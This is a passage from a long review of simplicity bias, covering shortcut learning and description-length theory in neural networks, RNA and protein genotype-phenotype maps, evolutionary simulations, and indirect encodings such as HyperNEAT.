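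Measured by program length, the memorised solution is far more complex than the general one. The training half has about 4,700 entries, and each answer takes log₂97, or 6.6, bits, so a list of the answers takes about 31,000 bits. A program for division modulo 97 might take a few hundred bits. Because the network memorises first, grokking is a counterexample to the claim that networks always find the shortest description first.

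It does not contradict every kind of simplicity bias, because rules of this kind are complex when measured by frequency. Teney and colleagues largely eliminated the delay by optimising activation functions for such rules, which suggests that it comes from a mismatch between the architecture's preferences and the rule. The late jump in accuracy may also hide steady progress. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites parity experiments by Barak and colleagues in which the useful signal in the network grew gradually while the loss curve showed no sign of it.

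The eventual switch from memorising to the general rule points to a preference for compact solutions. Once all the training answers are right, the training error cannot fall further, so something else must favour the rule. One candidate is weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued that the general rule can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, whereas memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows. The penalty should then favour the rule only if the training set is large enough. They confirmed a prediction of this account: a network that had already found the rule went back to memorising when they continued training it on a small enough set. Because this explanation relies on an explicit penalty, it is weak evidence of a bias in the architecture or in gradient descent alone.

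### One cue out of fifty

Training data often contain several cues that predict the label equally well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data with 50 such cues, one per coordinate. A single threshold separates the two classes in one coordinate, but each of the other 49 requires four thresholds because the classes occupy five alternating bands. The researchers define a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use that cue as well as possible.

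The researchers measured how much the networks relied on a cue by shuffling its values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex ones barely changed it. When they joined an MNIST digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or truck, the networks likewise used the digit and ignored the photograph. The researchers also proved that networks with one hidden layer rely on the simple cue in a simplified version of the data.

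The trained networks were less robust because their boundary depended on one of the 50 coordinates, so a small change in that coordinate could reverse the answer. A classifier that combined all 50 would keep its boundary far from the examples, as the maximum-margin theorem might lead one to expect. The networks also remained confident when several complex cues contradicted the simple one.

Relying on simple cues can also lower ordinary accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple cue less predictive, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the complex cues still allowed 100%. The networks kept relying on the simple cue. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered examples, solved the problem.

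### Simplicity, visibility and predictive strength

A handwritten digit is simpler than a photograph, but it is also easier to see, with bright strokes on a black background. The experiment with joined images therefore can't show whether networks relied on the digit because of its simplicity or its contrast. Paren describes cues with two terms from Hermann and colleagues (2024). A cue's predictivity is the share of examples in which it points to the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it.

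A simple cue may have low availability. In the digit-and-pixel test of Muon, for example, SGD learned to use the faint pixel only after it had learned to use the handwriting. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) reports that Hermann and colleagues found a bias towards available cues in nonlinear networks, especially deep ones, but not in linear models.

Researchers disagree about what makes a cue simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial images because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. According to Paren, they define simple features as those that can be computed from a low-dimensional projection of the input, meaning a few weighted sums of the input values. Under that definition, every coordinate in the data of Shah and colleagues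 is equally simple, whether it needs one threshold or four.

### Choosing a cue by description length

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine simplicity and predictive strength in one formula. They start from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. Suppose someone already has the inputs and we want to send them the *N* labels. We first send a model *p*, then the information that the model leaves open:

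total bits = *L*(*p*) + *N* × (average bits per label when using *p*)

Here *L*(*p*) is the description length of the model *p*. Some of the bits per label are unavoidable because they reflect randomness that no model can predict. The rest are waste, the extra bits per example used because *p* is not the best possible predictor. The theory predicts that a trained network will behave like the model with the smallest value of *L*(*p*) + *N* × waste.

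For example, suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and 0.2 extra bits per example, while a sound rule takes 110 bits to describe and no extra bits. For *N* examples, the shortcut's total is 10 + 0.2*N* bits and the sound rule's is 110, so the shortcut's total is smaller until *N* reaches 500. In general, the switch to the sound rule comes when *N* equals the difference in description length divided by the difference in extra bits per example. The switch therefore comes later for a simpler shortcut and sooner for a less reliable one.

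No procedure can compute the true description length of a network, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns:

1. Shuffle every cue except one, so that only this cue predicts the label.
2. Train a network on a few examples and count the bits it would need to encode the next block of labels. Then add that block to the training set, train a new network from scratch and repeat with larger blocks.
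3. Continue until more data no longer helps. The bits spent above the final level, added up over all blocks, are the estimate of *L*(*p*).

One test of the theory uses coloured images of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. The images come from two sources, called environments. In one, digits below 5 are green and the others are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. When three quarters of the images come from the first environment, colour alone gives the right answer 75% of the time and leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each label. Shape predicts the label perfectly but takes more examples to learn.

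Marty and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on training sets of different sizes, then shuffled the colours or shapes of the test images to measure which cue each network used. The networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. They switched at about the training set size the theory predicted, and at a smaller size when colour was less reliable. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump because it covers only models that use separate sets of cues.

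In this account, a cue is "simple" if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that learning speed on single cues predicts which cue the network relies on when it has a choice, but it does not show that networks prefer short programs in a language independent of the network.

The theory also concerns the number of examples, not the number of training steps. With very few examples, storing the labels takes fewer bits than describing any rule, so memorising is the best choice. For half of the division table, describing the rule takes far fewer bits than storing the answers, so the theory correctly predicts that the rule should be learned. It does not explain why the transformer memorised the answers first.

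### When more data harms robustness

More data makes a network more robust only if the robust rule is also the best predictor available. Marty and colleagues built a second version of their task in which the robust rule, using shape, is not the best predictor. They made the two environments equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label, and flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right at most 85% of the time. They also replaced the last column of pixels with a watermark, one of 50 random patterns for each environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour without error.

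Networks relied more on shape as the amount of data grew, up to intermediate sizes, and then less as they began to use the watermarks. Increasing the number of patterns delayed this shift to watermarks. Networks trained on the most data were the most accurate on images like those they were trained on, but the rule they learned can fail in a new environment.

Suppose we add such a rule to the earlier example, and it takes 610 bits and predicts slightly better than the sound rule. We now measure waste relative to this new rule, so the sound rule wastes 0.05 bits per example and the shortcut wastes 0.25. The table gives the total bits for each rule.

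| Examples | Shortcut | Sound rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 115 | 610 |
| 500 | 135 | 135 | 610 |
| 1,000 | 260 | 160 | 610 |
| 10,000 | 2,510 | 610 | 610 |
| 100,000 | 25,010 | 5,110 | 610 |

The sound rule gives the shortest total description only between 500 and 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect robustness. Using this in practice would require knowing which cue is sound and roughly where that range lies. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining shortens the description a complex rule needs, because the network already contains part of it. The network would then switch to the sound rule, and later away from it, with fewer examples. This could help or harm, but they did not test it.

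### Noise in the inputs and in the labels

Noise in the inputs can also make the function that best predicts the labels differ from the one that produced them, even with unlimited data. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits after flipping each bit with probability *p*. The labels came from the original strings, and the final test used strings without noise.

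One of their functions returns 1 if at least two of four relevant bits are 1. Suppose *p* is 0.32 and the learner sees 1000. There is a 54% chance that the original string had at least two 1s, so the best guess is 1, even though the function returns 0 for an original 1000. The same applies to the other three strings with a single 1, so the best rule for noisy data is "return 1 unless all four bits are 0". By calculation, this rule is right for 70.2% of noisy strings, compared with 68.0% for the true function, but it is wrong for a quarter of the original strings. It is also less sensitive, scoring 0.125 on the four relevant bits, compared with 0.375 for the true function.

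Peters and colleagues prove that noise usually has this smoothing effect. According to their formula for random functions of many bits, the average sensitivity of the best rule falls from 0.5 without noise to about 0.43 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.22 at *p* = 0.32.

Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the true function is also the best rule for noisy strings. Transformers did well on both. At modest noise levels, the median transformer learned odd majorities better than the best of 300 LSTMs, and transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did.

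The results were very different for 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but usually failed on the original ones. These failures alone do not prove that a simplicity bias was responsible, because any learner that predicts noisy data as well as possible will learn the wrong function.

The researchers therefore built a function with a much less sensitive alternative that predicts noisy strings almost equally well. The transformers learned the alternative. When an extra term in the loss rewarded sensitivity, they learned the true function instead, which is direct evidence that their bias toward low sensitivity caused the failure. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training strings. The extra term worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and transformers typically still failed on the four-bit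 majority, where the simpler rule predicts noisy data better. The effect also requires fairly high noise rates, which natural data may not have.

If fewer than half of the labels are wrong and the errors are random, the true function is still the best predictor. Paren trained transformers and fully connected networks on the parity of half the bits in a string, with up to 40% of the labels wrong. The transformers tolerated wrong labels better but had more difficulty with long strings. The fully connected networks often memorised the wrong labels.

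More data could even make the transformers worse. When trained on correct labels for a fixed 10,000 steps, they reliably learned parities on 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples, but failed on strings longer than 10 bits if every step used new examples. On 18-bit strings, test accuracy was 75.7% with 8,000 training examples and 50.1% with 80,000. When the number of steps was proportional to the size of the training set, accuracy with 80,000 examples rose to 100%. The larger set had only slowed learning, so this effect is unrelated to the switch to watermarks.

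In another test, each string contained five short parities that matched the label 60% of the time and a longer one that always matched. With 8,000 examples, both fully connected networks and transformers mostly failed to use the longer parity when it was 10 bits or longer. A constant supply of new examples improved the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse.

Paren attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but other explanations are possible. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected network and a lower learning rate. It also used dropout and weight decay, which the other network did not. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout slowed memorisation of random labels, so it may explain some of the transformer's tolerance of wrong labels.

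## Evolution in simulations and in nature

Training changes a network's weights, but only the resulting function affects the loss. Similarly, mutations change the genome, but natural selection depends on the phenotype, the form or behaviour that the genome produces. The genotype-phenotype map assigns each genome its phenotype. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that such a map can exist at any biological scale, from molecular folding to body plans.

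The best-studied map is the one from RNA sequences to structures. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of units that folds because some of its units bond in pairs. A program can quickly predict the pattern of bonds, called the secondary structure, from the sequence. A chain of 30 units has about 10^18 possible sequences but only about 3 million possible structures, so the average structure has nearly 400 billion sequences. The number varies greatly between structures. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021), the most common structure for chains of 20 units has about 10 billion times as many sequences as the rarest.

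An RNA structure that more sequences fold into is a larger target for mutation. If each structure's sequences were scattered at random among all the others, a mutation would produce any given structure with a probability equal to its share of all sequences. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, tested how closely RNA follows this pattern, starting from one structure with 460,557,583 sequences. Single mutations to these sequences could produce 8,638 other structures, and structures with more sequences generally arose more often, though with considerable scatter. Another 2,580 structures could not arise through a single mutation.

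### The arrival of the frequent

Schaper and Louis then calculated how long a population has to wait for a new form:

1. Take *N* individuals whose genomes have *L* units, and let each unit mutate with a small probability *μ* per generation. The population then has about *NLμ* new mutations per generation.
2. Suppose a fraction *φ* of the mutations to the current form's genomes produce the new form. It then appears *NLμφ* times per generation on average.
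3. The chance that it hasn't appeared after *t* generations is about e^(−*NLμφt*). This falls to one half at *t* = ln 2/(*NLμφ*), the median waiting time.

For example, 100,000 individuals with 100-unit genomes and a mutation rate of one in 100,000 per unit have about 100 new mutations per generation. The median wait for a form is 7 generations if one mutation in a thousand produces it, and 7 million generations if one in a billion does.

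The formula assumes that the population contains many different genomes. When mutations are very rare, nearly all individuals have the same genome, so a larger population mostly repeats the same trials. The trials change only when a neutral mutation, one that leaves the form unchanged, spreads by chance. In a large population of this kind, 3*Lρ* replaces *N* in the formula for RNA, where *ρ* is the share of mutations that are neutral. With 100 units and *ρ* = 0.5, even a very large population searches no faster than 150 varied individuals would. The wait is proportional to 1/*φ* in both varied and nearly uniform populations.

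In one simulation, Schaper and Louis followed 100 RNA molecules for 2 billion generations, starting from the structure they had examined. The population found only 4,933 of the 8,638 structures that a single mutation could produce. They also simulated populations in which two structures were fitter than the starting one. The more frequent of the two was much more likely to take over, even when it was much less fit than the other. Selection can act only on forms that exist, and the frequent structure often spread before the fittest had appeared.

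The arrival of the frequent concerns whether a fitter form appears in time to compete. It differs from survival of the flattest, in which two forms already compete at a high mutation rate and the one produced by more genomes can win despite its lower fitness.

The mechanism favours common forms, whether or not they are simple. It favours simple forms only if more genomes produce them, as the bound on output probability suggests they do.

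### Self-assembling tiles

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) tested both parts of this argument with polyominoes, shapes made of square tiles. They are a simple model of protein complexes, which are groups of protein molecules bound together.

A genome of 384 bits describes 16 kinds of tile by giving each side a number from 0 to 63. Side 1 sticks to side 2, side 3 to side 4, and so on, while 0 and 63 stick to nothing. Assembly starts with one tile and adds others at random wherever sides stick, until no more can be added. The program repeats the assembly 20 times for each genome. A genome has zero fitness if the resulting shapes differ or outgrow a 16 × 16 grid.

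The researchers evolved populations of 100 genomes and gave the same maximum fitness to every shape of exactly 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. Yet these 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

Symmetric shapes are common because they can use the same tile several times. A 2 × 2 square, for instance, needs only one kind of tile, with matching numbers on two adjacent sides. Most of the genome can then vary without changing the shape. Each additional side that must carry a particular number makes suitable genomes about 64 times rarer.

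To check that this was the cause, Johnston and colleagues drew 100 million random genomes and counted the shapes they produced. These counts closely predicted how often evolution reached each 16-tile shape. The bias also persisted under other mutation rates and fitness rules, including one that gave every shape a new random fitness in each run. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles but not why they were symmetric, because asymmetric 16-tile shapes were just as fit.

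This test measured a shape's complexity by the number of tile sides that its shortest known genome needs. Each required side also makes suitable genomes rarer, so a link between complexity and probability is almost unavoidable. The count of symmetric shapes does not have this problem. In *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) used a smaller version with only 22 possible shapes. They wrote each shape as a grid of 0s and 1s, measured how well it compressed, and found that simple shapes were still more probable.

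### Natural protein complexes

Johnston and colleagues compared the tiles with 34,287 protein complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures. These complexes fall into 120 bonding patterns. Among complexes of six proteins, the most common patterns needed few kinds of binding surface and were highly symmetric. Symmetric patterns were also far more common in the database than among all possible patterns of six proteins.

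The frequency of protein complexes fell with their complexity in almost the same way as the frequency of random tile shapes. The researchers think this match is partly a coincidence, because the tile model is so simple. But they conclude that protein complexes are symmetric mainly because mutation is biased toward symmetric forms, rather than because of some undiscovered advantage.

The evidence from proteins is weaker than that from tiles. In the simulation, the researchers set the fitness of every shape, so they could rule out a fitness advantage for symmetric shapes. Nobody knows how fit the asymmetric protein complexes that never evolved would have been. The Protein Data Bank may also be unrepresentative, because it contains only structures that scientists chose to study and managed to determine.

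### Natural RNA

RNA allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can fold random and natural sequences with the same program. Johnston and colleagues took 40,554 natural non-coding sequences, each 30 units long. These folded into 17,603 different structures, out of about 3 million possible. The common structures were more compressible than the rare ones. A structure's frequency in the database correlated with its frequency among random sequences, with a coefficient of 0.71.

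Longer natural molecules almost never share exactly the same structure, so the researchers grouped them into coarser shapes, which record how the paired sections are arranged but not their lengths. For 932 natural sequences of 100 units, the correlation between the shapes' frequencies in nature and in random sampling was 0.92.

In their 2021 study, Dingle and colleagues used a larger database and six lengths. They classified shapes in more detail at the two shortest lengths than at the others, so the number of shapes doesn't rise steadily with length.

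| Length | Natural sequences | Shapes found in nature | Possible shapes | Correlation with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,160 | 18 | about 10^4 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 8,619 | 63 | about 10^7 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 78,075 | 16 | about 10^6 | 0.94 |
| 85 | 76,143 | 25 | about 10^8 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 20,314 | 35 | about 10^9 | 0.95 |
| 126 | 14,318 | 68 | about 10^12 | 0.92 |

They drew 5 million random sequences for each of the two shortest lengths and a million for each of the others. These samples contained 224 of the 225 natural shapes, even though a million sequences are only about one in 10^70 of the possible sequences of 126 units. Martin and colleagues add that all 68 natural shapes of length 126 are among the 96 most frequent at that length.

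### What a match with random sampling can establish

The RNA results show that random sampling of sequences gives a good first prediction of which shapes occur in nature and how often, without any information about what the molecules do. They also rule out that all possible shapes were equally likely to evolve.

Selection still matters, because a random sequence with the right shape would probably not do the job of a natural molecule. Dingle and colleagues suggest that once evolution has found a shape that is good enough, selection mostly refines the sequence without changing the shape. They apply the same idea to laboratory experiments that select RNA for a particular task, which have repeatedly produced the same structures. They attribute the recurring structures to the bias and the molecules' ability to do the task to selection. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis.

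A match could also arise if selection favoured the same shapes as mutation. Shapes that are common among random genomes tend to be robust, meaning that many mutations leave them unchanged. If robustness is an advantage, selection would favour these shapes too, and researchers could not separate the two causes using the database alone. In the tile simulations, the researchers could change the fitness rule and see whether the outcome changed.

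The database is another source of doubt. The researchers removed identical sequences, but many of the rest may have inherited their shape from a common ancestor. If so, the number of sequences with a given shape depends partly on how far one family of molecules has spread, not only on how often the shape evolved independently.

Deviations from random sampling can be hard to interpret. The cloverleaf shape of transfer RNA, which helps cells build proteins, is much more common in the database than in random samples. Dingle and colleagues attribute this to scientists' special interest in the molecule, but selection could also have made the shape common, because every cell needs transfer RNA. Dingle and colleagues propose using such deviations to detect selection, which would work only if researchers could first correct for how the database was compiled.

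Because the same program predicted the structures of natural and random sequences, its errors could also make the two sets look more alike. Dingle and colleagues obtained similar results with another database, which infers structures by comparing related sequences, so the program's errors are unlikely to explain the whole match. They also cite the similar agreement between SGD and random sampling of networks. That agreement makes the mechanism more plausible in general, but it is not evidence about the history of RNA.

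### A model of the yeast cell cycle

A phenotype can also be a pattern in time. Johnston and colleagues studied a model of the cell cycle in budding yeast, with 60 equations and 156 parameters. They generated 5 million random parameter settings by multiplying each parameter's natural value by a random factor between 0.25 and 2. For each setting, they recorded whether the concentration of one important protein complex was rising or falling at 50 points in the cycle.

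Simple patterns were much more probable than complex ones. Yeast's natural pattern was both the simplest and the most probable of those found. But all the parameters came from a range around their natural values, which may have made the natural pattern more likely. The experiment also didn't test which patterns would keep a yeast cell alive, so it can't establish why yeast has this one.

### Dawkins's biomorphs

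The biologist Richard Dawkins invented biomorphs to illustrate the power of selection. They are branching figures that a computer draws from nine whole numbers, called genes. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. Dawkins bred new figures by repeatedly choosing among mutated versions.

Martin and colleagues allowed seven values for each of the first eight genes and eight for the ninth, then drew the figures for all 46,118,408 genomes. On a grid of 30 × 30 pixels, they counted about 9.8 million different figures. About 9 million came from only two genomes each, while the most common came from more than 100,000. The common figures were all simple, though some simple figures were rare too.

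Much of this bias comes from unused genes. A figure with two rounds of branching uses only three of the eight line genes, so the other five can take any of 7^5 = 16,807 combinations without changing it. With three rounds, only three genes are unused, giving 343 combinations. But when the researchers fixed the number of rounds at eight using the ninth gene, simple figures still tended to have more genomes that produce them. For example, many sets of overlapping lines can form a vertical line.

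Martin and colleagues then tested whether a frequent figure could beat a fitter one. They simulated a population of 500 that started with one figure and could evolve into either of two fitter ones, a frequent figure and a rare one that was the fittest of the three. All other figures had zero fitness. From the starting figure, 0.97% of mutations produced the frequent figure and only 0.019% produced the rare one. In 1,000 runs for each combination of fitness values, the frequent figure usually took over first. In most runs, the rare figure hadn't appeared by then.

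A rough calculation from these figures explains the result. With a mutation rate of 0.0001 per gene, the population had 0.45 mutations per generation, so the frequent figure appeared about once in 230 generations and the rare one about once in 12,000. A new form can die out by chance. By a standard approximation, a form with a 2% advantage spreads about 4% of the time, so the frequent figure would appear and then spread about once in 6,000 generations. That is twice as often as the rare figure appears at all, regardless of its fitness.

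### When frequency can outweigh fitness

Several features of the simulation favoured the frequent figure. New mutations were scarce, so the two figures rarely competed directly. In a population of about 6 million with the same mutation rate, the rare figure would appear about once per generation, and its higher fitness would matter much more. The frequent figure also had to be fitter than the starting one. When its advantage was smallest, it took longer to spread, and the rare figure had a slightly better chance of appearing first.

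A population that had evolved the frequent figure also couldn't reach the rare one with a single mutation. It would first have had to return to the starting figure, which selection made unlikely because that figure was less fit. If a direct route had existed, the frequent figure might have been only temporary, but the simulations counted only the first takeover.

Large differences in mutation rates also require a starting form with many genomes. A figure with only two genomes has at most 36 possible mutations, so the forms it can mutate into have similar probabilities. Martin and colleagues estimate that most of the figures Dawkins discussed are complex and have few genomes. If only such figures mattered, there would be no bias among them. Johnston and colleagues also expect the bias to be weak for traits such as height, which depend on small effects of many genes.

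The simulations assume that each genome produces one form, but *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) found that forms also differ in frequency when the same genome can produce several, in models of RNA, tiles and simplified proteins. The paper didn't test whether a frequent form would outcompete a fitter one.

### From one form to another

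Evolution doesn't draw a new genome at random in every generation. It modifies existing ones, so the starting form matters as well as the complexity of the new form. The 2025 paper by Dingle and colleagues tests a bound on the probability that a mutation changes form *x* into form *y*:

*P*(*x* → *y*) ≤ 2^(−*aK̃*(*y*|*x*) − *b*)

Here *K̃*(*y*|*x*) estimates how much extra information is needed to describe *y* once *x* is known. To calculate it, the researchers compress the descriptions of both forms together and subtract the complexity of *x* alone. If *x* is "abb", then "abbabbabb" needs little extra information, because it only repeats *x*. A mutation can therefore be likely to produce a form only if that form is simple or resembles the old one.

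They tested the bound on models of a daily rhythm, a network of genes, tooth growth in seals, self-assembling tiles and simplified proteins. For each starting form, they asked whether new forms that required more additional information were less probable, whether the upper bound on that probability fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and whether they could predict the line's slope.

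The models of rhythms, genes and teeth showed the general decline for roughly nine in ten starting forms. The tiles and simplified proteins showed it for fewer than half. Even the positive results for proteins are doubtful, because the data formed two separate clusters with almost nothing between them. The predicted slope was often wrong. The bound may still help predict which of two forms is more likely, since this doesn't require *a* or *b*, but many forms have probabilities far below the bound.

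The gene network is an exception. Its rule is a grid of random numbers, and random genomes showed no bias towards simple outputs, as with the earlier random grid. But mutations still showed a weak version of the expected decline. Mutations can therefore be biased towards forms that resemble the current one even when the map as a whole has no simplicity bias, so a decline of this kind is not, by itself, evidence that evolution is biased towards simple forms.

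### Selection for symmetry or function

The traditional explanation for symmetry in animals is that it is useful. *Lessons from nature* (2026) explains that matching left and right sides suit animals that move in a particular direction, while radial symmetry helps animals float with ocean currents. This is compatible with the explanation that mutation produces symmetric forms often, since selection could then keep them. It is difficult to work out how much mutation and selection each contributed.

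Ocklenburg and Mundorf, commenting on the symmetry paper, pointed out that asymmetry can also be useful, for example in brains and nervous systems. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) saw no reason to disagree. They noted that the two halves of the brain differ more in function than in anatomy, and that even protein complexes deviate slightly from perfect symmetry. They also stressed that symmetry is only one kind of simplicity. The branching of a lung, for example, can follow a simple rule without being symmetric.

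This reply makes the theory harder to refute with individual cases, because any useful asymmetric organ can be explained as selection overcoming the bias. Johnston and colleagues therefore predicted that early forms would be simpler than later ones, because evolution needs time to find rare forms, and that random mutations would more often simplify a form than make it more complex.

The first prediction is a weak test of a simplicity bias, because if life began with simple forms, later forms could become more complex just by spreading out from that starting point, even without the bias. The second is more specific and has some support. In experiments on developing teeth, disruptions and mutations were more likely to make the teeth simpler than more complex, and changes in leaf shape among flowering plants have also tended towards simpler leaves. The experiments are better evidence for a bias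 in mutation, because the evolutionary record of leaves also reflects selection.

Whole organisms are much harder to interpret than molecules. In *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026) compared the outlines of 944 organisms from 839 species with 15,389 artificial shapes. They measured how densely and evenly each shape and its internal skeleton filled the space around them. The organisms occupied only about 0.04% of the range that the artificial shapes covered. Shapes that combined a small, dense body with long, sparse appendages were especially rare.

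Simplicity bias is one possible reason for these gaps, but Dera and colleagues also give physical and functional ones. Surface tension tends to make the smallest organisms round, while gravity would crush a very large round animal on land. Large organisms also need enough surface to exchange energy and materials with their surroundings, and long thin appendages break easily. The measure of complexity also matters, because some of the missing shapes have a simple, regular layout and count as complex only because their parts differ greatly in scale. Random sampling of genomes could show whether mutation rarely produces such shapes, but nobody has a genotype-phenotype map for all living things.

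Selection seems to have worked against the bias toward simplicity in the evolution of teeth. In the model of seal teeth, random parameter settings produce teeth with few points much more often than teeth with many. Yet Dingle and colleagues report that teeth have become more complex in most groups of mammals, probably because complex teeth are better for some diets. A bias in mutation can slow such a change without preventing it. Researchers have suggested that teeth became simpler in the groups whose diet no longer required complex ones.

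## Evolved networks and searches over programs

Engineers who evolve neural networks or programs choose the genotype-phenotype map, whereas nobody chose the one that gives mammals their teeth. These engineers can therefore build in a preference for symmetry and repetition and then measure when it helps.

A direct encoding lists every part of a solution separately in the genome. A network with 800 weights then has a genome of 800 numbers, and the same useful pattern has to evolve separately for each leg of a robot. An indirect encoding gives a rule for building the solution, so one change to the genome can affect many parts at once. This makes repeated patterns easier to produce than exceptions to them.

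### How a small network sets the weights of a large one

Kenneth Stanley introduced compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs) in 2007. A CPPN is a small network that takes a position and returns a property at that position. To draw a picture, it takes the coordinates *x* and *y* of each pixel and returns a colour. Each unit applies a simple function, such as a Gaussian or a sine, to its input. A Gaussian has the same value at *x* and −*x*, so anything computed from it alone is symmetric. A sine repeats, so feeding it into a Gaussian gives a row of symmetric motifs, and adding *x* makes each copy slightly different.

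HyperNEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, uses a CPPN to set the weights of a larger network:

1. The experimenter places the neurons of the larger network at points on a grid.
2. For each pair of neurons that may be connected, the CPPN takes the positions (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) and returns the weight between them.
3. The larger network attempts the task, and its score becomes the fitness of the CPPN.
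4. The fittest CPPNs produce the next generation. Mutations change their weights and occasionally add a unit or a connection, so the CPPNs start small and grow.

For example, a CPPN that computes a Gaussian of *x*₁ − *x*₂ connects each neuron most strongly to those at the same horizontal position. That single unit sets every weight in a grid of any size. Later versions add inputs or outputs. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), the CPPN also takes developmental age as an input, so it can supply different weights at different stages, and has a second output that determines whether a connection exists.

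Such a rule can sometimes carry over to much larger networks. Merrild, Rasmussen and Risi (2017), in *HyperENTM*, evolved networks that store a sequence of bit strings in an external memory and then repeat it. Some that had learned to copy 9-bit strings could copy 1,000-bit strings without further training. However, the direct encoding did best on short strings. At 9 bits, only HyperNEAT found any solution, and only when it started from a CPPN that favoured connections between nearby neurons. The experimenters had also given matching inputs and outputs the same horizontal position, which built part of the solution into the layout.

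### Problems with more and less regularity

Earlier comparisons of direct and indirect encodings used problems that were highly regular or whose regularity was unclear. *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) therefore varied the regularity of three problems by degrees. Its main direct encoding used the same evolutionary algorithm as HyperNEAT but evolved each weight separately.

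In the simplest problem, a network with 81 weights had to match a list of target weights. Between 0 and 100% of the targets shared one value, and the rest were random. The direct encoding performed equally well whatever the percentage. After 100 generations, HyperNEAT outperformed it when at least 60% of the targets shared a value. After 1,000 generations, HyperNEAT was ahead only at 100% and tied at 90%. At 90%, it found the shared value easily but did not find the eight or so exceptions even after hundreds more generations.

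The second problem was to copy each of 49 input values to its own assigned output. HyperNEAT did better in every version, even when the assignments were random. This is probably because one pattern, a single connection switched on and 48 switched off, recurs for every input. On smaller grids, where the pattern recurs less often, HyperNEAT's lead shrank, and eventually it fell behind.

The third problem was to make a simulated four-legged robot run as far as possible in six seconds. Clune and colleagues made the problem less regular by adding a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees to some of the robot's 12 joints. HyperNEAT beat two direct encodings with at most one faulty joint. With 8 or 12 faulty joints, at least one of the direct encodings did significantly better. The faults also made the task harder for the direct encodings, so this comparison isolates the effect of regularity less well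 than the other two.

The robot's score did not reward regular movement, but all of HyperNEAT's best gaits were regular. Usually all four legs moved in unison, or three moved together and the fourth moved the opposite way. Most directly encoded robots flailed and tripped. When the researchers removed the six-second limit, only HyperNEAT's robots typically kept running after six seconds. One evolved CPPN with 9 units and 26 connections set all 800 weights of its controller.

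Changing the order of the legs on the grid also influenced which regularity appeared. All four gaits with left-right symmetry evolved when the two left legs were neighbours on the grid, and all seven with front-back symmetry evolved when the two front legs were neighbours. The numbers are small because most gaits had all four legs in step regardless of the order. But the researchers changed the encoding's geometry while keeping the robot and the score the same, so the results are direct evidence that the encoding was a source of the bias.

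### Repairing the exceptions

An indirect encoding handles exceptions to a pattern poorly because a change to the CPPN usually alters many weights when only one needs to change. Clune and colleagues combined indirect and direct encodings in an algorithm called HybrID, in which HyperNEAT produces a regular pattern of weights and a direct encoding then adjusts individual weights. HybrID matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and outperformed it on problems with some irregularity.

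Gradient descent can make the adjustments too. *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (Verbancsics and Harguess, 2013) used HyperNEAT to classify MNIST digits. HyperNEAT alone got 23.9% of the test images right, or 27.7% with a convolutional network. When HyperNEAT set the early layers and gradient descent trained the last ones, accuracy rose to 58.4%, or 92.1% with the convolutional network. The paper did not test random weights in the early layers, so it is unclear how much of the 92.1% was due to evolution and how much to the convolutional design.

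### A cost on connections

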